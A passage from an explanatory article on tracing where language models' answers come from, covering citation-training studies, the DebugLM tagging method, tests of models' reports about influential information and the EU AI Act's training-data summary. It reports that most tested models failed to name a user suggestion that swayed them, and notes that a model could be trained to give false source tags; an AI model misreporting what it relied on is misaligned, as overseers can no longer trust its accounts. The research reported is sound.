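| Training text | 100,000 documents about invented people | Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, fictional documents | Five fine-tuning datasets |
| Output | Answer and document identifier | Answer and document titles | Answer and, on request, a dataset tag |
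| Correct sources | 47.3% of right answers | 24–33% of citations | About 96% of tags |
| Main cost | About 80% more training tokens, worse prediction of ordinary text | Added text equal to 7 times the original tokens | Lower scores on general tests, slower answers |

In the first of these studies, the identifier had to appear after every sentence. Placing it once at the end worked only if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier. The model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, so it gave both the right answer and the right source about 42% of the time. The software allowed only existing identifiers, so even a wrong citation would lead to a real document. Each fact belonged to only one document, apart from reshuffled copies with the same identifier, so the test avoided cases where any of several sources would be sufficient.

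Real documents were much harder. When Huang, Chen and colleagues only added titles to the text, just 2.4% of the model's citations were right for both scientific papers and fictional documents. They then generated practice questions in two directions, from a title to its facts and from facts to their titles, which raised the figures to 32.6% and 24.4% respectively. More repetition without such questions helped the model name a document when shown its full text (from 27.0% to 74.6%) but not when shown an answer (from 7.8% to 6.0%).

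These scores measure whether the cited document supports the answer or matches the expected document. They don't establish that the model learned the fact from that document. Qwen had already been pre-trained, and pre-training data commonly includes Wikipedia. Without indexing, 20% of its citations to Wikipedia were correct, perhaps because an article's title is often just the name in the question.

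DebugLM trains on each example in two forms. One is an ordinary question and answer. The other adds a special token before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer, so a developer can later use the token to request the tag. The tags were right 95.9% of the time for Llama and 95.7% for Qwen. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier that used only the answers did slightly better, at 98.0% and 98.6%. The datasets covered subjects as different as medical advice and invented authors, so an answer's content revealed much about its source. When answers were single letters, methods that used only the answer failed, while DebugLM still did well, though it could also use the question.

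Mo and colleagues also tested questions that combined two sources and reported a success rate above 99%. They sampled ten responses, counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once, and did not penalize wrong tags.

After this training, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 58.6% to 52.1%. Qwen's fell by 1.4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data might have caused some of the loss, since the comparison was with the original models. Answers with tags took about 50% longer to generate.

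DebugLM can't tell fine-tuning sources from pre-training sources, because both of its training stages are forms of fine-tuning. If the clinic's date were in both the hospital's dataset and the pre-training text, the model would presumably still give the hospital's tag. Mo and colleagues warn that someone could also train a model to give false tags.

### Whether a model can report its own sources

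A user could ask the chatbot where it got the date. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested such reports in eleven leading models. They gave the models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end by naming any information they had relied on. If a model gave the suggested answer, they compared it with four answers from runs without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if at most one of the four matched it, and as not influential if three or more did.

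Nine of the models named the suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where it was influential. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it made no difference. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 55% and 23%. Averaged across the two kinds of case, GPT-5 mini's reports were correct 53% of the time and GPT-5.5's 66%, where guessing gives 50%.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on the models' own answers, changing only the final statement so that it matched the result of the removal test. This raised the average from 49–80% to 85–90%. Training only on users' suggestions worsened reports about other kinds of information, so the training data has to cover the kinds of source a model will encounter.

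By this standard, a suggestion is not influential if the model would have given the same answer without it. If the chatbot could give the clinic's date without the leaflet, the correct report would leave the leaflet out. Yet *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) found that models normally named the document as their source when it contained a fact they could also give without it, such as the capital of France. Such a report may describe either the evidence that was available or the evidence the model used.

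Afendulev and colleagues tested how four open models produce these reports. After a model had answered, they removed or replaced the vectors it had stored for the document, then asked about the source. On simple facts, the report never changed. They also replaced the vectors for the question and answer with those from another run that had the same words but a different document. Every report they tested then switched to match the other run. The models were therefore drawing on traces left while they answered, not rereading the document. Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that the reports are generally reliable.

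Models' reports about sources can also become less accurate as a conversation continues. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) had six open Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 models complete word pairs. The user supplied the second word in some pairs, and the model chose it in others. When asked immediately, the models recognized all of their own words. When asked after a whole block of pairs, they recognized 48% of their own words and 66% of the user's, and their confidence no longer indicated whether they were right. These models are much less capable than the current leading ones.

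All three studies concern text in the conversation. A model has even less evidence for a claim that it learned something from a particular website, because ordinary training doesn't store a link from the weights to the documents. When Huang, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for such sources, 23% of its citations were correct for Wikipedia questions, but none were correct for questions based on other web pages or scientific papers.

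### Hidden, rewritten and machine-written data

Outsiders cannot run most of these tests. They can delete text from a prompt, but they seldom have the training data or the pre-trained version of a commercial model. Pre-training and fine-tuning are also less distinct than they seem. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail* that one developer may pre-train on a dataset that another uses for fine-tuning, and that datasets change over time, sometimes leaving earlier versions inaccessible.

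When an article has been rewritten, it is harder to decide which version counts as the source. In *DataDignity*, Li and colleagues accepted any version that preserved the article's facts. That is sensible for verifying a claim, but a publisher who wants to know whether a developer used its version needs a stricter criterion.

Training on other models' outputs makes sources harder to trace. If a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on answers from a second model, a search of the fine-tuning data may find the clinic's date in one of those answers. The date's original source would then be in the second model's training data, which may be secret. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that biases and proprietary material can pass from model to model in this way.

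The EU's AI Act addresses part of the secrecy by requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training". The Act as adopted applied this duty to new models from August 2025 and gave models already on the market until August 2027. In the European Commission's template of July 2025, providers name large public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, and give general information about licensed data, user data and text generated by other models. The template groups sources by how the provider obtained them, not by training stage, and doesn't require a list of documents. The summary might therefore show that a developer had scraped the clinic's website, but not whether the training data included the page with the opening date, how many copies of the page there were, or whether the model learned the date from it.
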